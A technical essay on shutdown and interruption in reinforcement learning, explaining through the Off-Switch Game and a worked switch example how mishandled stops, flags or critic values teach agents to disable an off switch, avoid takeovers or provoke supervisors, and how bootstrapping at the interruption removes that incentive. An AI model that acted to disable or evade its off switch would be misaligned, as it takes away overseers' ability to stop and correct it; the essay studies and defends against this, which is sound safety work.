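*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) builds a theory of shutdown on this idea. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide. It tries to maximize the human's utility but is unsure what that is, so its only incentive to accept a stop comes from what the stop reveals about that utility. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth $+10$ or $-8$ to the human. Acting at once is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the plan's value and blocks it only when it is harmful, deferring is worth $0.5 \times 10 = 5$, so the robot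 has an incentive to keep its off switch. If a coin flip decides whether the robot is stopped, deferring is worth only 0.5 and the robot does better to act at once.

Their result depends on a competent human and an uncertain robot. A robot that is certain of its plan's utility gains nothing by deferring to the human, and loses something if the human sometimes errs. In their example, a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler should not offer the child an off switch. An ordinary policy-gradient agent is closer to the certain robot. Its reward function is fixed and it has no beliefs about what people want that a stop could change, so a stop only lowers its return.

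For such an agent, information about harm belongs in the reward, and the effect of a penalty depends on what it is attached to. Suppose a neutral update in the switch example has restored the direct route's value to 8, against 6 for the detour. If the designer then adds a penalty of 5 for every stop, the direct route drops to 5.5, because half the trips end in a stop, and the agent goes back to disabling the switch. Suppose instead that the supervisor was stopping the robot for driving too fast past a shelf at $c$, and the designer applies the penalty of 5 to speeding, whether or not anyone steps in. Disabling the switch no longer removes the penalty. If driving slowly lowers the route's value by 1, the slow direct route is worth 7, which is more than the detour.

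This answer requires the designer to state what was wrong as a rule, which they may not be able to do. If they can't, the stops can serve as labels for a learned reward model, which scores similar behaviour in every episode, including those that nobody interrupted. People can also directly express disapproval of avoiding the switch. *Parenting* (2019) trained an agent from a human's preferences between clips of behaviour, assuming that the human would never prefer a clip in which the agent avoids interruption. After 50 queries on a version of the Off-Switch grid, the agent's preferred policy did not press the button in any of 100 trials. The grid is tiny, though, and the preferences covered the one button that mattered. Leike and colleagues propose a general version of this approach, in which a reward predictor learns that disabling any interruption mechanism is bad. They warn that where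 feedback is scarce, an agent can still exploit a learned reward that is slightly wrong.

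## Adding the critic's value at the interruption

In the switch example, training teaches the agent to avoid the direct route because half the D episodes are interrupted before a last step worth 9. An actor-critic algorithm can restore that 9 by adding the critic's value $V(c)$ to the return when the episode stops, as PPO already does when a segment of data ends mid-episode. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) developed this method for time limits and called it partial-episode bootstrapping.

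### The procedure

Let $T$ be the time of the interruption, when the agent has just arrived in state $s_T$ and does not get to act there. For each earlier step $t$, the algorithm adds up the rewards as far as $T$ and then adds the critic's value of $s_T$, discounted by the number of steps in between:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t}\, r_k + \gamma^{T-t}\, V(s_T)$$

The sum excludes any reward or penalty after $T$. In the Off-Switch grid, it leaves out the penalty of 1 per step that the agent receives while the interruption tile holds it in place. After a termination, the last term is zero.

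GAE needs two flags to record how a step ended. The flag $d_t^{\mathrm{term}}$ is 1 if the task terminated, and $d_t^{\mathrm{trunc}}$ is 1 if a truncation or an interruption ended the episode. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a library of GPU routines for such calculations, gives the recursion in this form:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\,(1-d_t^{\mathrm{term}})\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,(1-d_t)\,\hat A_{t+1}$$

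Here $d_t$ is 1 if either flag is 1, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent reached before any reset. In the first line, only a termination sets the future value to zero. In the second line, both kinds of ending stop later temporal-difference errors from counting toward this step, because the next entry in the data belongs to another episode. At $\lambda = 1$ the result is $\hat R_t - V(s_t)$.

The critic's training target must follow the same rule. Many programs use $\hat A_t + V(s_t)$ as the target, which is correct whenever the advantages are. A program that computes the target separately needs the change in both the advantage and target calculations.

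GAE depends heavily on $V(s_T)$ just before an interruption. GAE is a weighted average of estimates that use the real rewards for one step, two steps and so on before switching to the critic. If the data stops after $n$ steps, the $n$-step estimate also gets the weight meant for all the longer ones. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) derives this effect for episodes that terminate early and suggests renormalizing the weights over the steps that exist. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and three steps left before an interruption, 90% of the weight falls on the estimate that ends in $V(s_T)$, so nearly all of any error in that value passes into the advantage.

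### The repaired switch example

An episode that the supervisor stops at $c$ contains no step taken from $c$, so under the new rule it provides no training data for $V(c)$. The critic learns $V(c)$ only from episodes that continue, which all earn 9 from $c$ onward. A stopped D run now scores $-1 + 9 = 8$, the same as a completed one. For a policy that picks each action half the time, the start state has value 7, the advantage of D is $+1$, and the gradient is $8 - 6 = +2$.

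The result no longer depends on the stopping probability, provided that the supervisor leaves some episodes uninterrupted for the critic to learn from. Adding the critic's value also removes the noise that the stops caused. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage used to be $+3.25$ for a completed D run and $-5.75$ for a stopped one. It is now $+1$ for both, at every $\lambda$.

Repairing only the actor's return is not enough. If the critic still counts stopped episodes as zero from $c$ onward, it learns $V(c) = 4.5$. A stopped D run then scores 3.5, the average for D is 5.75, and the gradient is $-0.25$, so the agent still learns to disable the switch, though more slowly. At $\lambda = 0$ this repair has no effect. The critic supplies the future reward for every D run, and the gradient is again $-2.5$.

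The same calculation applies to the Off-Switch grid. With an accurate critic, the direct route would score 42 whether or not the tile stops the agent, while the detour past the button would score 38. A2C should therefore leave the button alone, but this prediction is based on the grid's rules and still has to be tested in a training run.

### Why the average stays the same

The example is too simple to show that the method works in general, for instance when the rewards after the stop are random or when the supervisor reacts to what the agent does. The general argument comes from probability theory. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the true expected return from state $s$ under the current policy if nobody interrupts. At each time $t$ in an episode, add the rewards so far to the value of what is still to come:

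$$M_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V^\pi(s_t)$$

This is a running forecast of the episode's total. It rises after good luck and falls after bad luck, and its change over one step is

$$M_{t+1} - M_t = \gamma^t\bigl[r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\bigr].$$

The bracket averages to zero by the Bellman equation for $V^\pi$, so the expected next value of $M$ equals its present value. This makes $M$ a martingale, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Jia and Zhou (2021), in *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space*, show that rewards so far plus value form a martingale exactly when the Bellman equation holds. Their discrete-time proof covers a fixed horizon without discounting, and discounting only adds the powers of $\gamma$. They call the result straightforward, but knew of no earlier work in reinforcement learning that had stated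 it explicitly.

A supervisor cannot change the average forecast by choosing when to stop, provided the decision to stop at time $t$ depends only on what has happened up to $t$, perhaps together with a coin flip. Between $t$ and $t+1$, the stopped forecast changes by $M_{t+1} - M_t$ if the episode is still running and by zero if it is not. Whether the episode is still running is already settled at time $t$, and the expected change is zero either way. Adding up the steps gives $\mathbb{E}[M_T] = V^\pi(s_0)$, which is the optional stopping theorem. It holds if episodes have a maximum length, and also for unlimited episodes if rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1.

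A policy gradient needs the result for each action. After the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ is $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ by definition. Every later change in the forecast averages to zero, up to whatever time the supervisor chooses. With an exact critic, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat R_t \mid s_t, a_t\bigr] = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t).$$

Subtracting $V^\pi(s_t)$ leaves the action's advantage without interruptions. The same holds for GAE at any $\lambda$, since $\lambda$ only shrinks the later TD errors, which average to zero. On each visit to a state, each action's expected contribution to the policy gradient is therefore the same as it would be without a supervisor.

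### What the supervisor may and may not know

The argument still holds when the supervisor reacts to the agent's behaviour. A supervisor who stops every fast approach to a shelf and no slow one satisfies the condition, because the approach has already happened by the time they interrupt. A method designed for time limits therefore also works for interruptions that depend on behaviour.

The decision to interrupt must not depend on the future. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, analyze a related problem with the same tools. They train robot policies with GRPO on tasks with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the forecast $M_t$ is the probability of success given what has happened so far. If a robot drops a hammer and fails to pick it up again, the drop and the attempted recovery get the same negative advantage, and they want to withhold the penalty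 from the later actions. They prove that removing the feedback after a suitable time, such as when failure has become certain, leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the choice of that time uses only the past. Their practical method shows a vision-language model the whole failed attempt before the model chooses the cutoff, and they show that using hindsight in this way can shift the expected gradient even if each candidate time would be harmless on its own.

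Bootstrapping also gives biased results when the choice of which episodes to cut depends on how they ended. Suppose a reviewer goes through finished logs and cuts each episode that ended badly at the moment it started to go wrong. Adding $V$ at the cut replaces known bad outcomes with average ones, while the good outcomes stay as they are, so the actions before the cut look better than they were.

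A live supervisor can cause the same error by acting on information that the critic doesn't receive. Suppose the last step of the direct route is worth 18 when the aisle is clear and 0 when somebody is standing behind the shelf, with equal probability, so it still averages 9. The supervisor stops the robot only when somebody is there. Completed D runs score 17 and stopped ones score $-1 + 9 = 8$, so the average is 12.5 when it should be 8. The gradient becomes $+6.5$, which favors the direct route too strongly.

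Giving the critic the supervisor's information would solve this, since the stopped runs would then score $-1 + 0$ and the average would return to 8. The policy doesn't need this information. Zhao and colleagues likewise let the history in their analysis contain more than the policy observes, as long as the policy's action probabilities stay the same. But if the supervisor always stops the robot when somebody is there, the critic gets no episodes from which to learn that the last step is worth 0 in that case.

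The supervisor also has to decide whether to interrupt before the policy picks its next action. A person who vetoes a proposed action has seen that action, whereas $V(s_T)$ averages over all the actions the policy might have chosen. Take the takeover version of the switch example, in which the supervisor rejects D at the start half the time. If the algorithm credits each rejected proposal with the correct start value of 7, D averages 7.5 and the gradient is $+1.5$, which still points toward D but shrinks as vetoes become more common. The correct value to credit is that of the rejected action, $Q(s_T, a_T)$, but an ordinary critic does not estimate it. Leaving rejected proposals out of the update causes a different bias, because whether a proposal is left out depends on the action.

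### States beyond the stop

When an interruption ends the episode, the data lack the actions the agent would have taken afterward. Bootstrapping corrects the credit for earlier actions, but no value added at $s_T$ can restore the later actions' contribution to the gradient. Zhao and colleagues call the expected contribution of future actions, given the history so far, the "remaining conditional credit." It equals the gradient of the expected success from that point on.

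In the switch example, nothing is missing, because the last step involves no choice. In a longer task, the agent still gets less practice on the late steps. If the policy is a table, this mostly just slows learning. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) gives a clear example from value-based learning, in which the agent jumps back to the start with a fixed probability before each action and the algorithm makes no value update across the jump. The resets change which trajectories the agent experiences but not a tabular agent's optimal policy. The extra practice near the start can also speed up learning, as the title indicates.

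With shared parameters, the missing visits can change what the agent learns. Suppose a single speed setting governs the robot's whole route. Driving faster lowers expected return by 1 before $c$ and raises it by 1.5 after $c$. Without interruptions, the two contributions sum to $+0.5$ and the robot learns to speed up. If half the episodes stop at $c$, the later contribution counts half as much, and the sum is $-1 + 0.75 = -0.25$. The robot then learns to slow down, even though every advantage in the data is correct. A large network can vary its behaviour along the route more than a single speed setting can, so the conflict should usually be milder but still present.

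The update is therefore neutral for each visit to a state, while the number of visits still depends on the supervisor.

### Takeovers and handback

The algorithm has to split the agent's data at both the start and the end of a takeover. When the supervisor takes over at step $T$, the algorithm treats the agent's data as if the episode had stopped, adds $\gamma^{T-t}V(s_T)$ to the return, and cuts the trace. When the supervisor hands back control in a later state $s_U$, a new segment of data begins. Its returns count only rewards received after $U$, and the algorithm doesn't credit those rewards to actions taken before the takeover. The supervisor chose the actions in between, so the algorithm has to mask those steps in the policy update.

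Suppose that, half the time, the supervisor in the switch example steers the robot around the shelf for six steps, at a penalty of 1 each, and hands back control one step from the goal instead of ending the episode at $c$. A D run with a takeover earns $-1 - 6 + 9 = 2$, so D averages 5. The gradient is $-1$, and the agent again learns to disable the switch. If we cut the return at the start of the takeover and add the critic's value there, the first step scores $-1 + V(c) = 8$ in every D run. The last step, after handback, is a separate stretch with a return of 9. The gradient is then $+2$.

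Cutting the return also removes an incentive to seek interruption. If the supervisor is better at the task than the robot, an uncut return rewards the robot for getting into situations where the supervisor takes over. If the return ends when the interruption starts, the supervisor's skill doesn't affect it.

The return can instead continue from the state at handback. *ReBound* (2026), a method for learning agile driving without manual resets, does this after collisions. It discounts the value of the state after recovery by the length of the recovery. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a recovery of 50 steps and a later state worth 100, this adds about 60 to the driver's return. Treating the collision as a termination would add 0, and treating the recovery as a single step would add 99. ReBound's target suits collisions, because the driver should learn that they waste time. For an interruption that the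 agent should ignore, the same target would teach the agent to avoid long takeovers and to prefer supervisors who leave it in a good position.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* also lets returns run through the takeover. Its training loop draws the onset, duration and supervisor of each takeover at the start of the episode, so the timing cannot depend on the drone's later behaviour. The program keeps updating the policy's memory while the supervisor flies and resets it only when a new episode begins. A cut-and-restart version should treat memory the same way and restart only the return at handback, since the drone still needs to remember what happened.

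### Experiments with time limits

Pardo and colleagues first used a small grid with two goals, which gave rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gave a reward of −1, staying put gave 0, and an episode ended after three steps or at a goal. They trained Q-learning agents from random starting cells, with random actions and $\gamma = 0.99$. The standard agent, which treated the time limit as a termination, learned to head for the nearest goal. An agent that was given the time remaining headed for the nearest goal if it could reach it in time and otherwise stayed put, which is the best policy if the limit is part of the task. The agent that bootstrapped at the time limit headed for the 50-reward goal from every cell.

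The difference follows from their formula for the standard agent. From any cell that is not next to a goal, one move in three reaches the time limit, so the agent counts the next cell's value only two thirds of the time. A cell next to the large goal is worth 49. One cell further out, the standard agent's value is $-1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.99 \times 49 \approx 31$, while bootstrapping gives $-1 + 0.99 \times 49 \approx 47.5$. This reduction compounds with distance, so the standard agent can value a nearby goal worth 20 more than a distant one worth 50.

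Pardo and colleagues then tested PPO on simulated robots, using the same 10 random seeds for each task. The method required only one change to the algorithm, which was to continue bootstrapping from the last state in GAE. They trained Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Walker, a two-legged one, in episodes of at most 300 steps and evaluated them for up to a million steps. On both, PPO with bootstrapping did significantly better than standard PPO, including standard PPO trained with the default limit of 1,000 steps. The paper's introduction reports that a Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. When they instead made the time limit part of the task and showed the Hopper how long it had left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which they call a "photo finish".

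The third task had no terminal state. A ball pushed a cube to a target and earned a reward of 1 each time the cube arrived, after which the target moved. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and evaluations lasted 1,000. The bootstrapping agent again scored far higher. In a separate gridworld experiment using Q-learning and 30 seeds, a large replay buffer harmed learning, and bootstrapping almost removed that harm.

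Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) repeated the comparison in *Learning to Locomote* with TD3, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm, and averaged 10 runs per setting. Bootstrapping helped most with the Ant and HalfCheetah robots, which reach the time limit more often than robots whose episodes tend to end in a fall.

Pardo and colleagues write that their method is "valid for any early termination causes", not only time limits. The martingale argument supports this claim under the conditions above. These experiments show that bootstrapping works with neural networks and PPO. But none of them included a supervisor who stops the agent in particular places, so they don't show how well bootstrapping prevents an agent from learning to avoid a switch.

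In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the critic cannot predict time-outs because the robot does not observe how long the episode has lasted. A supervisor who always steps in at $c$ is different, because the critic can learn to predict the interruption. Without the repair, the critic lowers the value of $c$ itself, which gives the agent a specific state to avoid.

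### Flags in training software

For years, OpenAI's Gym, the most common interface between training programs and their environments, made it easy to miss why an episode had ended. It returned a single flag, `done`, and recorded in a separate field whether a time limit was responsible. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that many programs ignored this field. In July 2022, only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" handled the distinction correctly.

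Version 0.26 of Gym replaced `done` with two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`, and its successor Gymnasium kept them. The developers considered putting the extra information inside the old flag but decided against it because old programs would have silently ignored it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail in this kind of training.

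*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) illustrates the two flags with a car race of a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the driver can cross the line in a way that would cause a crash a moment later, but if it is a truncation, the driver learns to keep the car under control as though the race went on. The paper describes truncation as time-based, while the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* defines it more broadly as any ending from a condition outside the task, such as a robot leaving its permitted area. An interruption fits this wider definition, so the program should set `truncated` when a supervisor ends an episode.

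Even with both flags available, a program can use the wrong final state. Training programs usually run many copies of an environment at once and reset each copy as soon as its episode ends. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) explains that in Gymnasium's same-step mode, the environment returns the first observation of the new episode and puts the true last observation in a field called `final_obs`. A program that passes the returned observation to the critic adds the value of the start state instead of $V(s_T)$. In Gymnasium 1.1, some tools that rescale observations do not support this mode because they would leave `final_obs` unscaled.

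Next-step mode, the default, returns the true last observation and resets on the following call. That avoids the problem but creates a false step, in which the environment ignores the agent's action and starts a new episode. *The Value of Autoresetting* gives code for GAE in this mode and warns that the program must mask the false step.

Another mistake is to let the trace cross from one episode into the next. A programmer who knows that only terminations set the future value to zero may use `terminated` in both lines of the recursion. Temporal-difference errors from the next episode then enter the interrupted episode's advantage estimates. With an accurate critic, these errors average to zero and add only noise, but an inaccurate critic also adds bias.

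Zehnder describes a subtler error, in which a program starts the recursion at the end of a batch from the critic's value instead of from zero. This counts the value twice, because it already enters through $\delta_t$. If a program did the same at an interruption, the agent would learn to seek interruptions.

The switch example shows how much each mistake matters. The figures assume $\lambda = 1$, a policy that picks each action half the time, and a critic that has converged to the values its training targets imply.

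| Treatment of a stop at $c$ | Score of a stopped D run | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bootstrapping | 8 | +2 |
| Both flags merged, stop counted as a termination | −1 | −2.5 |
| Correct return, but critic trained with merged flags | 3.5 | −0.25 |
| Value of the reset observation | 5.33 | +0.67 |
| Trace crosses into the next episode | 8 plus the next episode's advantage | +2, with extra noise |
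| Critic's value counted twice | 17 | +6.5 |

Using the reset observation reverses the gradient's sign once the supervisor stops more than two thirds of the D episodes. The table doesn't show this problem because the gradient there still favors D, and a test with rare interruptions would not reveal it either.

The opposite error is to add a value after a real termination. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this the most common bug in return calculations and recommends checking that the critic's target equals the immediate reward at every terminal step. At an interrupted step, the target should equal the reward plus $\gamma V(s_T)$, with $V(s_T)$ computed from the true last observation.

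Some programs add $\gamma V(s_T)$ to the last reward and leave the rest of the code unchanged, as the 2021 work on walking robots does. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) explains that this is safe for on-policy methods such as PPO, which use their data at once and discard it, so the stored value matches the current policy. An off-policy method may reuse a step long after the critic has changed, so it should store the last observation and recompute the value each time.

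*rl-triton*, released in 2026, has separate inputs for terminations, truncations and the values to add, but Zehnder notes that the advantage routine of PufferLib, a library built for very fast simulation, takes a single `dones` flag and has no way to supply a value at a truncation. Speed is a weak reason to leave out the distinction, because in Zehnder's test of a PPO update for a network with two layers of 1,024 units, the whole advantage calculation took about 2% of the time even with a slow sequential loop.

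Because errors of this kind produce finite, plausible numbers, Zehnder compares every routine with an independent step-by-step implementation before timing it.

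## When the critic's value is wrong

Even if a program sets the right flags and uses the true last observation, bootstrapping still credits an interrupted run with whatever number the critic outputs. In the switch example, the correct value at $c$ is 9. A critic that counted interruptions as endings outputs 4.5, which is too low to stop the agent from disabling the switch. A team could end up with such a critic if it fixed the actor's return but kept an old critic checkpoint.

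### How much error the switch example tolerates

Let $v$ be the critic's estimate at $c$ and $q$ the probability that the supervisor stops the run there. At $\lambda = 1$, D averages $8 - q(9 - v)$, so the gradient toward D is

$$2 - q\,(9 - v).$$

With $q = 1/2$ it reaches zero at $v = 5$, and any lower estimate teaches the agent to disable the switch.

| Estimate at $c$ | Score of a stopped D run | Gradient at $\lambda = 1$ | Gradient at $\lambda = 0$ |
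|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2.5 | −7 |
| 4.5 | 3.5 | −0.25 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 7 | 6 | +1 | 0 |
| 9 | 8 | +2 | +2 |
| 12 | 11 | +3.5 | +5 |

At $\lambda = 0$ the threshold rises to 7, because the estimate replaces the last step in every D run, including runs the supervisor doesn't interrupt. At the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, the threshold is about 5.2.

The threshold also depends on how often the supervisor steps in. At $\lambda = 1$ it is $9 - 2/q$, which is 1 when the supervisor stops a quarter of the runs and 6.8 when it stops 90%. The critic that counts interruptions as endings learns $9(1-q)$, so it gets worse as interruptions become more frequent. Combining the two gives a gradient of $2 - 9q^2$, so fixing only the actor's return works until the supervisor stops about 47% of the runs.

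The 2 in these formulas is how much the detour lowers the agent's return. If the button were right beside the direct route and pressing it lowered the return by only 0.2, an estimate below 8.6 would be enough to teach the agent to press it. In general, the agent learns to avoid interruption if the critic undervalues the interrupted state by more than the return lost by avoiding the interruption, divided by $q$. The critic therefore has to be very accurate when the off switch is easy to disable.

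An estimate above 9 makes interruption attractive. In the table, this pushes the robot toward D, the correct choice. But suppose the robot can also pass close to the shelf, which raises the chance of a stop from 1/4 to 3/4 and changes nothing else. If $v = 12$, passing close gains $\tfrac12 \times (12 - 9) = 1.5$ per run, and the robot learns to provoke the supervisor. If $v = 4.5$, passing close loses 2.25 per run. The robot is indifferent only if the critic's estimate is exactly 9, the correct value.

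### What the data can teach the critic

Suppose the critic trains on every arrival at $c$. An arrival that continues has a target of 9. A stopped arrival has no later reward, so its target is the critic's own current value. The average update is

$$V \leftarrow (1-q)\cdot 9 + q\,V.$$

Subtracting 9 from both sides shows that each sweep through the data multiplies the error by $q$. Starting from 4.5 with $q = 1/2$, the estimate is 6.75 after one sweep, already past the threshold of 5, and 7.875 after two. Recovery is much slower when interruptions are frequent. At $q = 0.9$, a critic that starts at zero needs 14 sweeps before the gradient favors D, and at $q = 0.99$ it needs 149. Leaving the stopped arrivals out of the critic's data removes this slowdown, but then the critic learns from only a fraction $1-q$ of the arrivals.

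At $q = 1$ the update is $V \leftarrow V$, which any number satisfies, so a table keeps its initial value at $c$. If that value is zero, the gradient is $-7$ at every $\lambda$, and the agent learns to disable a switch that always works. A neural network gets its value at $c$ by generalizing from other states. If that value is wrong, the training loss doesn't reveal the error, because the target at $c$ always equals the prediction. More data of the same kind doesn't help.

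This same coverage problem led Orseau and Armstrong to let the probability of obeying an interruption approach 1 only slowly. A critic needs less data than Q-learning because it only has to estimate how well the current policy performs beyond $c$. But that value changes whenever the policy does, so some runs must be left uninterrupted throughout training.

Uninterrupted data is scarcer with several agents. In the exploration proof of *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each of $m$ agents is interrupted with probability $\theta$, so the chance that at least one is interrupted is $1-(1-\theta)^m$. For ten agents at 20% each, this is 89%. A critic that estimates the value of all ten agents' joint state would get uninterrupted data from about one step in nine.

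### When all the reward comes at the end

In the switch example, an interrupted run has at least earned its real penalty of 1. A language model that solves a mathematics problem or repairs a program typically gets one reward, after the last token. If someone stops the run before that, its whole return is the critic's estimate. Without discounting and at $\lambda = 1$, the advantage of each token is

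$$\hat A_t = V(s_T) - V(s_t).$$

For a completed run, the first term is the actual reward, and an error in $V(s_t)$ adds noise but no bias. Both terms are estimates if the run is interrupted. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a paper on training language models to use tools, scores each segment of a run by such a difference and notes that the sign of the difference is reliable only if both predictions are accurate.

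Raising $\lambda$ and using larger batches are standard defences against a poor critic, but neither works here. Raising $\lambda$ gives the real outcome more weight, but an interrupted run has no outcome. Larger batches reduce noise but not bias. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO and GRPO over more than 1,200 training runs in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they measured how closely each method's average update pointed along the true gradient. For the PPO variant that relied most on its critic, the average update drifted further from that direction as training went on. With large enough batches, GRPO overtook this variant in six of seven settings, while the variants that relied less on the critic usually matched or beat GRPO. Their runs had no supervisor to interrupt the agent, but the problem is relevant here because an interrupted run relies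 completely on the critic.

### How accurate language-model critics are

Research from 2025 and 2026 has found large errors in these critics, and the errors do not all point the same way.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B to solve competition mathematics problems with long written reasoning. Following common practice, they initialized the critic from a reward model. Reward models learn to score finished answers, and this one gave unfinished text lower scores the earlier it broke off. This inflated the advantages of early tokens, responses became shorter, and accuracy collapsed. With responses limited to 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. Pretraining the critic and training it on the actual outcomes raised PPO's score to 41.9%. If a supervisor had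 stopped some of these runs, a critic that undervalues unfinished work would have made stops look harmful and taught the model to avoid them.

*Start Classifying* (2026) found the opposite error in a pretrained critic. Using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it estimated the true chance of success from a partial solution by sampling 256 continuations. The standard critic, trained with squared error, was overconfident about solutions that would probably fail. Where the true chance was below one half, its Brier score (a mean squared error for probabilities) was 0.296, while a constant prediction of one half would have scored at most 0.25. On AIME 2024, failed runs had an average advantage of −0.597, which means the critic had valued them at about 0.6. With a critic like this, a failing model would gain from being stopped before the end.

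The paper's alternative critic sorts values into 101 bins and learns by classification. It lowered the Brier score in that range to 0.121, and average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.7%. Its values were better centered than the standard critic's but separated failed runs from successful ones less. By the same subtraction, they averaged 0.46 for failed runs and 0.54 for successful ones, against 0.60 and 0.77 for the standard critic.

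In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how values change within a response. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and sampled 128 to 256 continuations from each of 19 points along 64 responses. The true chance of success often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's prediction hardly changed. They call this value flattening. In FrozenLake, a grid maze with holes, it was worse in larger mazes.

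They trace part of the problem to the training loss. When the only reward $R$ comes at the end, every token in a response has the same target. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ the average over the response, the squared error splits into

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

The second term penalizes any variation within the response, including correct variation. Neighboring tokens also produce nearly identical updates, which reinforces the effect.

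If the critic gives every state the same value, $V(s_T) - V(s_t)$ is zero and an interrupted run doesn't update the policy. Training can still steer the policy away from interruptions. Suppose three approaches to a problem succeed 90%, 80% and 40% of the time, and the critic gives every state the average, 0.7. If the supervisor stops the best approach in four runs out of five, it scores $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.74$ on average. Training then shifts the policy toward the second-best approach, which scores 0.8 because the supervisor never interrupts it.

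Some critics output impossible values. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems with rewards of 0 or 1, and the critic's linear output went outside that range. A stopped run credited with more than 1 would outscore every finished run. They stabilized training by passing the output through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1. Removing this bound in a later run on about 40,000 problems slowed learning and lowered the score on AIME 2025.

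### What explained variance leaves out

The studies above measured accuracy by sampling continuations, which is expensive. Li and colleagues' test needs more than 150,000 of them. Most teams track explained variance instead:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Explained variance is 1 if the critic predicts every outcome and 0 if it does no better than a constant. In *Knowing When to Ask*, explained variance on held-out runs ended at 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.79 for a larger one. If half the runs succeed, a critic at 0.76 is typically off by about a quarter of the full reward, although part of that error comes from chance that no critic could predict.

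Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use the sign of explained variance to decide whether to use the critic. They prove that the critic gives a less noisy baseline than the batch average when explained variance is positive, and a noisier one when it is negative. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps, during which the model's success rate was low and unstable. Adding random noise to a good critic's output on FrozenLake lowered performance, and more noise lowered it further, so the poor critic was a cause of the poor learning.

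But a baseline only has to reduce noise, whereas a bootstrapped value has to be correct. Explained variance doesn't change when a constant is added to every prediction, so a critic that is too low by 4.5 in every state can score a perfect 1 and still train the agent in the switch example to disable the switch. When explained variance is computed across many prompts, a critic can also score higher by predicting which problems are hard, even if its values are flat within each response. Li and colleagues found that during PPO training, the critic got better at telling successful responses from failed ones while its predictions within each response became flatter.

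Explained variance also depends on the choice of target. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, it rose almost to 1 while training was unstable, because the target contained the critic's own earlier predictions. Any target for an interrupted run contains such predictions, so only completed runs should count toward the measure. Even a high score on real outcomes can mislead. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) tried the classification critic from *Start Classifying* on a coding task, and its explained variance approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed, presumably because a collapsed policy's results are easy to predict.

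A better check for interruptions is to pick points where the supervisor tends to step in, let some runs continue from there, and compare the average outcome with the critic's average prediction. The difference corresponds to $9 - v$ in the switch example.

### Improving the critic

The most thoroughly tested remedy is warm-up, in which the critic trains for a while before the policy starts to change.

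| Study | Model and task | Warm-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 50, 100 or 150 steps | AIME accuracy of 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% after 100 further steps |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Sokoban and FrozenLake | 200 steps | Faster and steadier learning |
| Qi and colleagues | 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1,460 problems | Length not given | No benefit |
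| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, coding | 30 steps of 512 responses | Used in every run, so no comparison |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, command-line tasks | 250 updates of 64 runs | Used in every PPO run, so no comparison |

The last two rows each used around 16,000 runs without improving the policy. Too much warm-up can also hurt, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Warm-up helps with interruptions only if the critic's data is right. If the supervisor is active and the program counts stops as endings, warm-up trains the critic to output 4.5.

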